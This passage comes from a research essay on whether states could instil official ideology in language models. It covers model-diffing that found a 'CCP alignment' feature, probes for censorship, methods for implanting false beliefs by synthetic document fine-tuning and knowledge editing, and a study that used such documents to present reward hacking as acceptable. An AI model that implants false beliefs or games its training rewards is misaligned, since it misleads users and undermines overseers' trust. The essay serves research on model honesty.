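Training reduces the total error of the two reconstructions. A feature for floods will probably help with both models, so both of its directions will be long. If a feature helps only with model A, its direction in model B should shrink. The relative length shows which case applies:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally important in both models, and a value of 1 means it belongs to model A alone. In practice the value never quite reaches 1, because training rewards a feature for reducing either model's error, and nearly every feature ends up contributing a little to both. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) compares this to a bilingual dictionary whose editor insists on an equivalent for every word. The French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, is translated as "disorientation", which hides the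 fact that English has no word for it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the crosscoder's dictionary in advance into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. The crosscoder rebuilds A's vector using only A's features and the shared ones, and likewise for B. A feature exclusive to one model therefore has a direction of length zero in the other, and training no longer pushes it to become shared.

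They used this design to compare Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of vectors from the middle layers of the two models. Qwen's section contained a feature they call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When they weakened the feature, it gave a more truthful answer, and when they strengthened it, it produced something like propaganda. Llama's section contained an "American exceptionalism" feature. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, but weakening it had no clear effect.

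The researchers repeated these steering tests on 30 prompts for each feature and had an AI model rate how closely the answers followed the relevant ideology. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. When the researchers strengthened the features and asked about other countries, the models still began to talk about the Communist Party or the United States. Each feature therefore seems to concern one country's narrative rather than propaganda or national pride in general.

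To check exclusivity another way, they trained a linear map that converts one model's vectors into the other's, much as in model stitching. They passed each feature through the map, steered both models with the result, and had an AI judge rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Both ideological features scored 5, the maximum, so the converted feature did not reproduce the original's effect. This is less conclusive than it sounds, since the map minimises its average error over a large sample of text and may translate a feature badly simply because the feature is rare.

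### What the features show

Reserving a section for exclusive features helps the crosscoder find them but also makes it more likely to put features there that don't belong. In tests on artificial data, where the researchers knew which features were exclusive, their design found more of them than a standard crosscoder but generally produced more false positives. In the real models, most features in the exclusive sections corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening and checking its findings with separate tests. They selected the political features from a much longer list, and earlier research had led them to expect such features.

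The "CCP alignment" feature appeared in all five crosscoders trained with different settings or random starting points. American exceptionalism appeared in four, and narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. A "CCP alignment" feature also appeared in a DeepSeek model when it was compared with one from OpenAI. But DeepSeek built this model on Qwen3-8B, so the result is weaker support than one from an independently developed Chinese model would be.

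A model can lack another model's feature for a topic and still know about that topic. Llama can presumably describe the Communist Party's positions well, even though it has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's. The method also doesn't reveal where a feature came from. Developers might have trained it in deliberately, or it might have formed because of what was in the training text. Finding a national ideology inside a model, as with the American feature, is therefore no evidence that a government put it there.

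Weakening the Chinese feature made Qwen's answers more truthful, so the model must have stored some of the information in those answers. The steering tests show that a single direction can change whether the model's answers follow the official line. They provide much less evidence about how many facts it stores, because the ratings over 30 prompts measured ideological alignment and coherence, not factual accuracy.

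### Does the model know the truth?

Recognising a sensitive subject is different from knowing the facts about it. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes to separate politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones in models from several companies. The probes were 100 per cent accurate, but so were probes that separated food from technology. With 48 questions, each represented by a vector of thousands of numbers, a probe can separate almost any two groups, and it succeeded even when Frank assigned the labels at random.

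A fairer test left one subject out of the probe's training data and then tested the probe on it. Accuracy was 94 to 100 per cent in the best layers, so the models seem to represent political sensitivity in a general way. But a model could represent a question about 1989 as sensitive without representing what happened. Representing sensitivity doesn't automatically lead to censorship either, since Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, distinguished the sensitive questions internally but refused none of them in English.

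Frank then tried removing the direction that separated sensitive questions from ordinary ones. In three of the four models tested, most answers were then accurate or partly accurate. But the models had already been answering many of the questions, and the change was small. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4.

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but began to make things up. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and only about 1 per cent of its answers were accurate across different strengths of the intervention. But Jiralerspong and Bricken obtained more truthful answers from the same model by weakening a different feature, which suggests that its censorship does conceal some knowledge. Frank attributes the made-up answers to the removal of a direction that carried information about the events as well as their sensitivity.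 About a fifth of the answers after the removal were incoherent, which also suggests that the intervention damaged the model somewhat.

So a wrong answer under pressure proves little about whether the model learned the fact. Pan and Xu's example of a model that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist is just as ambiguous. The model might have learned who he was and produced a false answer instead of saying so, or it might have guessed from his name alone. The same doubt applies to the 20 per cent of reference facts that Qwen3-VL-8B still contradicted after honesty training. Recovering a fact shows that the model had learned it, but the model may also have learned facts that weren't recovered.

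Researchers could help distinguish ignorance from censorship by asking the same model about equally obscure people and events that no government censors. If it makes as many mistakes about Peruvian politicians as about Chinese dissidents, ignorance is enough to explain them. Repeating the question should also help, because a model that is guessing would probably call Liu a Japanese scientist in one conversation and a Korean painter in the next, while a prescribed answer should stay much the same.

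A model could also classify its own answers correctly by relying on their style. One of Qwen3's false answers began with the claim that the government "has always been committed to" protecting Uyghur traditions. A model could learn to classify that kind of sentence as false without having any information about Xinjiang. To test this, researchers would need to rewrite true answers in official prose and false ones in neutral prose. A model that relies on style would then tend to misclassify both.

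| Answer | Verdict if the model judges facts | Verdict if it judges style |
|---|---|---|
| True, neutral prose | True | True |
| True, official prose | True | False |
| False, neutral prose | False | True |
| False, official prose | False | False |

Most of the answers Casademunt and colleagues used were probably of the kinds in the first and last rows, where the predictions agree. But style can't explain their honesty training results, because being able to spot a slogan wouldn't give a model the names, symbols and events in the reference facts.

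The hardest explanation to rule out is that the model reproduces a different source. It was trained on foreign reports as well as party newspapers, and honesty training may only change which of them the assistant imitates. Some of the transcripts fit this explanation. When given the role of an unbiased assistant, a model produced the facts and sometimes added the false version as an example of what a censored model would say, as one would expect from training on both kinds of source.

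The reference facts cannot settle the matter because they came from an American model. On subjects such as Tiananmen, they will usually be both true and consistent with most foreign sources. A better test would use points on which common foreign accounts are wrong. For example, many people abroad believe that the killings of June 1989 took place mainly in Tiananmen Square, although most of the victims died in the streets around it. If a model places the massacre in the square after honesty training, it has replaced the official account with a popular one. If it places most of the deaths in the streets, it is at least drawing on better sources.

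Even that would not show which account the model relies on when nobody asks for one. None of these studies gave a model a task like the estimate of hospital admissions, where the answer depends on what happened and the wording doesn't invite either version. The evidence so far suggests that the official version is often output conformity, because the models store facts that contradict it. Without such a test, we can't tell whether they believe the contrary version.

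### What the models had read

The names and events that Qwen3 produced after honesty training almost certainly came from its training text. Its developer must therefore have trained it on a good deal of uncensored material, whether from foreign websites, Chinese writing from outside the mainland or the output of other models. The developers of all the models in these experiments probably trained them on both the official and the uncensored accounts, then trained them, or allowed them, to give only one.

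These results don't predict what would happen if a state instead built its training data from official sources. Honesty training cannot recover what a model never learned. It could not get Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, to describe the Second World War. If a model were trained only on doctrinal text, honesty training might well produce the official version again, because the model would have learned no other.

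Researchers could test this on a small scale by training two otherwise identical models, one on mixed text and the other on text with every contrary account of a few events removed and the official account added. Both models would then receive the same censoring post-training, followed by the same honesty training. The first model should recover the facts, as Qwen3 did. If the second also recovered them, it would have inferred them from their traces in the rest of the text, as we would expect for an event as far-reaching as a famine if the convergence argument is right. If it still gave the official version, researchers could then test whether it also reasons from that version.

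## Can a model be trained to believe something false and reason from it?

Researchers have implanted false claims in models that had already learned the truth, then tested whether the models reasoned from those claims. Most of the claims concern baking, physics or recent news rather than a state's doctrine. The experiments are still the most direct test of the convergence argument, which predicts that a capable model will represent a false claim as false even while reciting it. That prediction was wrong for many plausible claims.

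### Three ways to implant a claim

The easiest way to make a model assert a claim is to put the claim in its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation. Slocum and colleagues had an AI model write 20 prompts for each false claim, each as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best.

Knowledge editing changes a small part of the model directly. The method they tested, AlphaEdit, treats a matrix of weights in one layer, W, as a lookup table. A vector k represents the subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, and multiplying it by W gives a vector that leads the model to say 350 degrees Fahrenheit. The edit adds a change Δ, so that the same subject leads to a new vector v* and the answer 450:

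(W + Δ)k = v*

It also requires Δ to have no effect on K₀, a large collection of vectors from other text:

ΔK₀ = 0

Synthetic document fine-tuning, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on further training instead. Slocum and colleagues' version has four steps.

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting evidence and consequences.
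2. Have a language model think of many kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news reports, textbooks and academic papers, then write and revise 40,000 of them.
3. Mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that the model does not start mentioning the claim everywhere.
4. Train a finished assistant to predict all this text, as in pretraining.

The training never shows the model a question with the desired answer, so if the model later asserts the claim in conversation, it has learned the claim from documents in a quite different format. The documents for one claim came to about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 to generate. Models usually began to adopt the claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

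### Why edited facts stay isolated

If someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about which country the tower is in and which river flows past it should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) calls these changes ripple effects and reports that the leading editing methods often failed to produce them. The tests covered only single edits and implications one or two steps from the edited fact.

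Edits can also change facts that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes this mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations of different facts. AlphaEdit's second equation is meant to prevent this. For any vector q in K₀, (W + Δ)q = Wq, so whatever the model retrieves with q stays the same. But this also preserves related facts that should change.

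The newer method did no better on implications in Slocum and colleagues' tests. To edit in a whole story, they had to break it into single sentences, and they could not find a sentence length that worked well. For example, "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is too short for the model to connect with a particular vote in Kansas, while a longer sentence makes the vector that the edit depends on less distinct. The edited models often picked up one detail of a story without the rest, and adding more versions of each sentence did not help.

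### Which claims took hold?

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and grouped the claims by how plausible they were to begin with. The table summarises the results for synthetic documents. Its last column comes from a demanding probe of a smaller model.

| Kind of claim | Example | Used in tasks and reasoning | Kept under challenge | Probe told it from true facts |
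|---|---|---|---|---|
| News from after the model's training data | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Earlier news | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Yes | Mostly | For two of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Much less reliably | Yes |

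The first row is the least informative. The real events in that group were surprising, so even the original model often rated the false version as more likely.

System prompts did nearly as well as synthetic documents at getting models to use a claim in related tasks, but prompted models gave up the claim more readily when challenged. Kansas voters actually rejected the amendment by 59 per cent to 41. When told to answer from first principles, the model with the system prompt gave this result. The model trained on documents repeated that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48, and defended that claim against a second model over several turns, citing high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model eventually conceded that its story did not hold together.

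More time to reason made little difference. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position in at most 10 per cent of cases. They point out that developers may not have trained such models to question their own beliefs, so a future model might do better.

The results were different for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. The model had evidently kept both the false law and the true one and used one or the other depending on the question, so it did not believe the false one.

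Contrary evidence had a large effect on every kind of claim. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of what really happened, models often gave up the implanted claim. The original model was similarly ready to give up a true belief when the search returned a false account, so this does not show that the models had doubted the implanted claim all along. Pointing out a conflict with some other known fact had much less effect. The models tended to reply that the matter required a nuanced understanding, and kept both beliefs.

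### What made the documents work?

The variety of the documents mattered a great deal. When Slocum and colleagues replaced them with paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about as well but used the claim much less in indirect reasoning. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents mattered little.

The scripted news that Waight and colleagues studied is plentiful but has very little variety, because the government has hundreds of newspapers print the same article. If the result carries over, such text should teach a model to recite the official version but do little to teach it to reason from that version. To teach the reasoning too, a state would need textbooks, memoirs and technical reports that take the claim for granted, which a language model can now write cheaply. Such documents might also influence a model's answers in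 more languages. Slocum and colleagues trained their models on English documents only, yet the implanted claims came out equally strongly in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, whereas the scripted Chinese news had weaker effects in English.

Warnings gave surprisingly little protection. Every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Before training, the model could recognise the documents as false when asked. Training on them still implanted the plausible claims about as well as it did without the notices, which weakened belief only in claims that contradict basic knowledge.

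One change did prevent belief. The researchers began the training conversations with an instruction to pretend the false claims were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. It seems to have learned to assert them only as part of a role. A developer who teaches an assistant doctrine as a role might therefore get output conformity without belief.

### Do implanted claims look like knowledge inside the model?

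With an ordinary truth probe, most implanted claims looked true and the facts they replaced looked false. The result was the same when the claims came from a system prompt, even though the prompted models dropped them under pressure. So the ordinary probe cannot distinguish believing a claim from following an instruction, as other experiments on probes also suggest.

Slocum and colleagues designed a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They then trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. Because some of the synthetic documents were true, the probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic material. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all those about news from after the model's training data ended, and three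 of the five about earlier news.

The probe may pick out a claim for reasons other than the model's disbelief. The researchers found that it relied partly on features for what is normal or unsurprising, probably because the synthetic documents used words like "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages. It also relied on a feature that responds to conspiracy theories, which looks more like real doubt.

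In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a different method, a Jacobian lens, on Qwen3-8B. The lens translates a vector from the middle of the network into the words it makes the model more likely to produce later. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the translation while the model dealt with a claim. The count was about as low for a false claim on which a model had been trained as for true facts, but much higher for other false claims. The training had changed how the model represented that one claim without stopping it from recognising other falsehoods.

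### A belief that failed to guide later learning

A model can pass all the tests of belief and still not learn as a believer would. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used a claim about reward hacking, which is cheating to earn a high score in training, for instance by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to cheat this way often become deceptive or malicious in other situations, but usually not if the training instructions explicitly permit the cheating.

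Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably, kept to this view in debates and approved more of its own cheating. Next, they trained it on programming problems where it could cheat. If the view had worked like a real belief, learning to cheat should have caused little further misbehaviour. But these models scored higher on a combined measure of misbehaviour (0.37 to 0.55) than models that had learned to cheat without the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

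Documents can steer later learning in other cases. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same training in good behaviour, but the models adopted different values depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand. Jose and Stastny also linked reward hacking with particular ethical positions previously unconnected to it. They suggest that documents can create a new association but are less able to override an old one. The claim they tested is partly a value judgement, so the result may not apply to plain facts. But much official doctrine consists of value judgements, and on many subjects it would have to override associations the model already has.

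### What does implantation cost?

Sutradhar and Roger found no measurable loss of general ability in models trained on a single false claim. These models did as well as the original, within the margin of noise, on tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science and school mathematics.

They did find damage that such tests miss. They asked models whether each item on a list was real, with 24 real items and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts and an invented river. The models trained on one false claim lost much of their ability to tell the two groups apart. A state that implants one convenient fiction might therefore get a model that is more likely to believe unrelated ones.

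Implanted claims also turn up in answers where they don't belong. One of Slocum and colleagues' models, trained on a false story about a drug for motor neurone disease, mentioned the drug when asked how to choose a career in health policy. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data and putting a short tag at the start of each synthetic document both reduced this, but neither eliminated it. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted one.

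### One falsehood and everything attached to it

Suppose a state wants a model to believe the simplified official version of June 1989. The table lists some of the facts that would have to change with it.

| Kind of fact | What most accounts record | What would have to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Soldiers opened fire at Muxidi, west of Tiananmen Square, late on 3 June | An armed attack on the soldiers before they fired |
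| Casualty figures | Hospitals took in large numbers of civilians with gunshot wounds | Far fewer wounded, or only armed rioters among them |
| Biographies | Ding Zilin, a professor, founded a group for bereaved families after soldiers shot her teenage son | Another cause of death, and another reason for the group |
| Foreign reports | Embassies and journalists described soldiers firing on crowds | Many separate mistakes, or a coordinated fabrication |
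| Later events | Western governments imposed arms embargoes | Embargoes that rested on false reports |

Each replacement has consequences of its own. If Ding's son died in some other way, the testimony of his friends and the police surveillance of his mother need new explanations too. Even a very good method would leave gaps. If 20 connected facts each changed correctly with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of one another, the chance that all of them changed would be

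0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The real chances would not be independent, but the example shows how quickly small failures add up. A model with such gaps could deny the killings when asked about them and still give a high estimate of gunshot admissions, because that estimate depends on a fact the training did not change.

A whole doctrine is harder to implant than a single claim because its claims must also fit one another. Fifty claims form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, any of which might conflict. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 falsehoods in one model at once, so the number of claims is not in itself an obstacle. But those falsehoods were unrelated, and the researchers say they did not study connected systems of belief or beliefs about values. Success with the Kansas vote is therefore weak evidence that a state could implant its full history of the twentieth century.

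*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports an experiment on how far a broader outlook spreads. Researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift weakened as questions moved further from the subjects of those conversations, but it still affected results on a separate test of gender bias.

A state could try to save effort with a single explanation that covers many contrary facts, for example that hostile foreign powers invented the reports, paid the witnesses and misled the governments that imposed embargoes. Even a vague explanation might do, since some models reconciled an implanted claim with contrary facts by calling the matter nuanced. But an explanation becomes less plausible the more facts it has to cover. Slocum and colleagues tested an extreme example, which they placed in the same group as the inverse cube law. This was the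 claim that Western intelligence agencies had invented the Berlin Wall and that workers built the real one only in late 1989, to provide evidence for the story.

The poor results in that group are not much reassurance about real doctrine. No state needs its model to believe that two plus two varies from place to place, which was another of the claims. Official accounts often concern who fired first, how many people died or what a leader intended, and a false answer to such a question may conflict with little else the model has learned. A state can also make its version easier to implant, for example by admitting that some civilians died in Beijing and changing only the number and the blame. It could also estimate its chances in advance. On most of Slocum and colleagues' measures, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in a two-choice question explained nearly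 60 per cent of the variation in how well training implanted the 24 claims.

### Does the convergence argument survive?

Slocum and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters from three families. The larger models held the implanted claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones, although the argument implies they should have resisted better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tried, was among the easiest to convince. But all these models are well behind the leading ones of 2026, and Sutradhar and Roger think implantation could become harder as models gain stronger prior knowledge and get better at noticing conflicts with it.

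A defender of the argument could also reply that it depends on documents that contradict the false belief, and that the experiments left these out. The model trained briefly on documents that all supported the claim and on web pages that presumably hardly ever mentioned it, so training did not penalize the false belief. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that, when training texts conflict, models tend to adopt the more frequent claim or the one from sources that look more trustworthy.

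Researchers could restore the pressure by implanting a claim and then continuing ordinary pretraining, with the usual share of documents that contradict it. If the model returned to the truth, and larger models did so sooner, the convergence argument would survive as a claim about models trained on evidence from both sides. A state could still try to prevent that return by training on its doctrine last or, if the event left few enough traces, by filtering out the contrary documents.

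## Which parts of an official ideology can evidence contradict?

Evidence can refute nearly all the claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted, such as those about the result of a vote or the behaviour of Roman concrete. A doctrine also includes explanations of why things happened, interpretations of what they meant and judgements about what matters most. The convergence argument relies on training that penalises bad predictions, so it can apply only to the parts of a doctrine that affect what a model should predict.

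### Seven kinds of claim

Democratic governments seldom require anyone to repeat their official positions, but they take every kind of position found in an authoritarian doctrine. The table gives examples and what could count against each.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | Iraq held stockpiles of banned weapons in 2003 (United States, Britain) | Inspections, documents, witnesses |
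| Causal claim | Bad weather caused the famine of 1959–61 (China, for many years) | Comparisons between provinces and years |
| Counterfactual | Invading Japan would have cost more lives than the atomic bombs did (United States) | Similar cases, indirectly |
| Interpretation | The Red Army liberated Eastern Europe (Russia) | Facts that the account leaves out |
| Definition | The fighting in Algeria was not a war (France, until 1999) | How people ordinarily use the word |
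| Legal claim | Catalonia has no right to secede (Spain) | Legal texts, for anyone who accepts their authority |
| Value judgement | Order matters more than the right to protest (China) | Other values |

Predictive training works most strongly against false claims about checkable facts, because other documents contradict them. It can also work against false causal claims, but the model then has to combine evidence from many places. Suppose a state blames bad weather for a high death rate. In this invented example, provinces with low grain quotas had 10 deaths per thousand people a year in good weather and 12 in bad weather, while provinces with high quotas had 30 and 33. A model that blamed the weather would predict these death rates badly. A defender of the official explanation could still argue that the high-quota provinces differed in some other way, so causal claims leave more room for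 dispute than casualty figures do.

"Without the party there would have been chaos" is a claim about a history that didn't happen, so no documents record it. China's twentieth century happened only once, so a model can only reason from other countries, and its answer depends on which ones it treats as similar. South Korea and Taiwan gave up authoritarian rule and remained orderly, whereas Yugoslavia broke up in war after its Communist party lost control. Some counterfactuals have much firmer support. For example, doctors know roughly how many children would catch measles without vaccination because they can compare many towns and years.

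Interpretations select and arrange facts, so two of them can conflict without either containing a false sentence. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models neutral descriptions of historical events and conflicting accounts from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The models favoured particular countries' accounts, and simple instructions to be unbiased had little effect. Changing the country labels also affected the models' judgements and sometimes strengthened the bias. If the models had judged the accounts only by their accuracy, the labels should have mattered much less.

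### Describing and praising with one word

Some words, which philosophers call thick terms, both describe a thing and evaluate it. A standard example is "cruel", which describes how someone acted and condemns it. "Democracy" has become a thick term too. Almost every government now claims the word because it is a form of praise.

The descriptive part of the word breaks down into questions that evidence can answer:

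- Can voters remove the national government?
- May rival parties compete for power?
- Do officials consult the public before they make a law?
- Do most citizens say that the government serves their interests?

A Western political scientist would usually give most weight to the first two. The Chinese government, which calls its system "whole-process people's democracy", emphasises consultation and results. Both could agree on all four answers about China and still disagree about whether to call it a democracy. This is how Waight and colleagues' Llama model could call China's system a form of democracy while giving much the same account of how China is governed.

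Training on text from both sides gives a model no particular reason to adopt either usage, except that one may be more common. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss et al., 2026) treats the contrast in its title as a dimension of political bias in models. Any such measurement has to separate factual statements, such as that North Korea holds no competitive elections, from value judgments, such as that competitive elections are worth having.

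A state can't redefine a word like "democracy" without limit, because the word sounds like praise only on account of what people ordinarily take it to describe. If a government applied the word to every system it approved of, listeners would learn only that the government approved, and the word would soon stop sounding like praise.

### When rival accounts fit the same evidence

Two historians might agree on every order, troop movement and death in June 1989. One says that China's leaders acted to save their own power, and the other that they acted to save the country from collapse. Either motive could have left the same records. Philosophers call this underdetermination: the evidence fits more than one account and so does not settle which is right. Bayes' rule shows what happens to the odds between two accounts, H₁ and H₂, after someone learns the evidence E:

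P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

If both accounts make the evidence equally likely, the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. For a language model, the starting odds might reflect how often each account appears in its training text, or a bias in training toward simple solutions. Several models could therefore converge on the same account of the leaders' motives even though the evidence doesn't favor it. This underdetermination can be temporary, since a newly opened archive might contain evidence that favors one account.

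The problem also limits what convergence can show in general. Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually approach the truth. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected in 1981 that many successful theories, including theories of the aether, had turned out to be false. Landau and Keren point out a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models approach a shared statistical model of whatever produced their data. This reading leaves open what the underlying reality is like. It is enough for the convergence argument when a doctrine denies a documented shooting, but not when two accounts of the shooting predict the same documents.

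### Who governs Taiwan, and whose territory is it?

The government of the Republic of China moved to Taipei in 1949 after losing the civil war on the mainland, and it has governed Taiwan ever since. It collects taxes, issues currency, commands the armed forces and holds competitive elections. The People's Republic of China, which governs the mainland, has never administered the island. Anyone can check these facts, and Beijing assumes them in its frequent complaints about "the Taiwan authorities".

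The dispute over whose territory Taiwan is rests partly on premises that evidence cannot contradict. Beijing argues, roughly, that Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895 and gave it up after the Second World War, so it became Chinese again. It adds that the People's Republic replaced the Republic of China as the government of the whole country in 1949, and that a change of government does not alter a country's borders. Opponents accept the dates but reject the inferences, replying that Japan renounced Taiwan in the 1951 peace treaty without saying who should receive it, that the Republic of China never ceased to exist, or that the people who live on the island have the right to decide. Evidence can establish what the treaty says, but not whether a state's title to territory should depend on inheritance, effective control or the wishes of the inhabitants.

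*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* does not separate the two questions. Its author, Ju-Chun Ko, is a member of Taiwan's legislature. Some of his ten test questions are factual, such as who governs Taiwan and what its capital is, while others ask whether Taiwan is a country and which country it belongs to. He applies the same rule to all ten. An answer passes if it contains none of a list of phrases associated with Beijing's position, does not evade the question, and acknowledges the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China. The table applies this rule literally to invented answers.

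| Question | Answer | Accurate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Taiwan? | Taipei. | Yes | Fail, because it mentions no institution of the Republic of China |
| Who governs Taiwan? | Its elected government, though Beijing calls it a province of China. | Yes | Fail, because it contains "province of China" |
| Which country does Taiwan belong to? | Governments disagree about this. | Yes | Fail, because it does not acknowledge sovereignty |
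| Which country does Taiwan belong to? | None. The Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state. | Depends on legal premises | Pass |

Ko scored the answers himself, with a second reviewer for ambiguous cases, and may have been more lenient than the rule. Even so, the rule treats one side's legal position as the correct answer, and an official in Beijing could reverse the test by changing the list of phrases. A low score also does not show whether a model gets facts wrong, such as the name of Taiwan's president. Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10, but its service returned an error message for several questions, including the date of Taiwan's National Day, and some of its other answers called Taiwan an inalienable part of China.

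Some official statements about Taiwan include a historical claim that evidence can contradict. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included the claim that Taiwan had been an inseparable part of China's territory "since ancient times". But no mainland government administered the main island before the 1680s, and Japan ruled it for fifty years. A state could drop the historical claim and keep the legal one, which does not depend on ancient history.

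The statistics in the study also need correcting. Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models were inconsistent across languages, but his results show only 12. The other three, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-R1, fell short of a perfect score but received the same verdict in both languages on every question. Only DeepSeek Chat showed a statistically significant difference by Ko's test. It passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and none in English that it failed in Chinese. That test is unreliable for so few questions. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

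Separate scores would be more informative. Researchers could grade the factual questions for accuracy and, for the others, record which legal premises the answer adopts and whether it presents them as disputed. It would also help to ask indirect questions, such as which currency a traveller needs in Taipei and which government the police there report to. A model that accepts Beijing's claim should still answer New Taiwan dollars and the government in Taipei. If it gets all such questions right, accepting the claim has not made it less accurate, and predictive training has not pushed it to abandon the claim.

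### Do models' values converge too?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report that models' preferences grow more alike as the models become more capable. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and from the choices they estimated each outcome's utility, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. Because a model does not always choose the same way, each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

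P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. To compare two models, the researchers took the cosine of the angle between their lists of utilities. This similarity was greater among models that did better on a broad test of knowledge.

There is a less interesting explanation for at least part of the trend. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models choose more consistently, so the estimates of their utilities probably contain less random error. Suppose that two models have identical values, which contribute a variance of s² to each list of utilities, and that independent errors add a variance of e². With utilities centred on zero, the similarity will be about

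s² / (s² + e²)

If the two variances are equal, this is 0.5. Reducing e² to a quarter of s² raises it to 0.8 without changing either model's values. A high average is also weak evidence about the few outcomes on which a doctrine takes a position, just as a high average similarity between representations is weak evidence about a single fact.

Critics doubt that fitted utilities amount to values. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that a real preference should extend to new cases. They took 100 of the original outcomes and had an AI model write three less attractive and three more attractive versions of each. A model that chooses an outcome over some alternative should be at least as likely to choose a more attractive version over the same alternative. GPT-5.4 Mini kept to this order across all seven versions in 54.1 per cent of comparisons, or 74.3 per cent when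 it could reason first. The larger GPT-5.4 was less consistent, at 41.3 and 58.6 per cent. The test is strict, because one small reversal anywhere in the sequence counts as a failure. If each of the six steps independently had a 95 per cent chance of going the right way, about 74 per cent of sequences (0.95⁶) would pass. The best result is therefore compatible with mostly orderly preferences.

A preference that a model states when forced to choose may also have little influence on what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven recent models, six of them Chinese. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4 per cent of their further choices on average, yet the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier studies that also found models' stated values diverging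 from their actions or choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) adds that the context in which a company deploys a model changes the model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues may therefore have found convergence only in what models say they prefer. A model that merely expresses the preferences a government wants would be another case of output conformity.

### Shared text or similar post-training?

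Mazeika and colleagues suspect that preferences converge because developers pretrain their models on overlapping data. If so, a state with enough text of its own could avoid the convergence. Post-training is another way to avoid it. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and the new preferences carried over to situations outside the training examples. A government could presumably use a simulated party congress instead.

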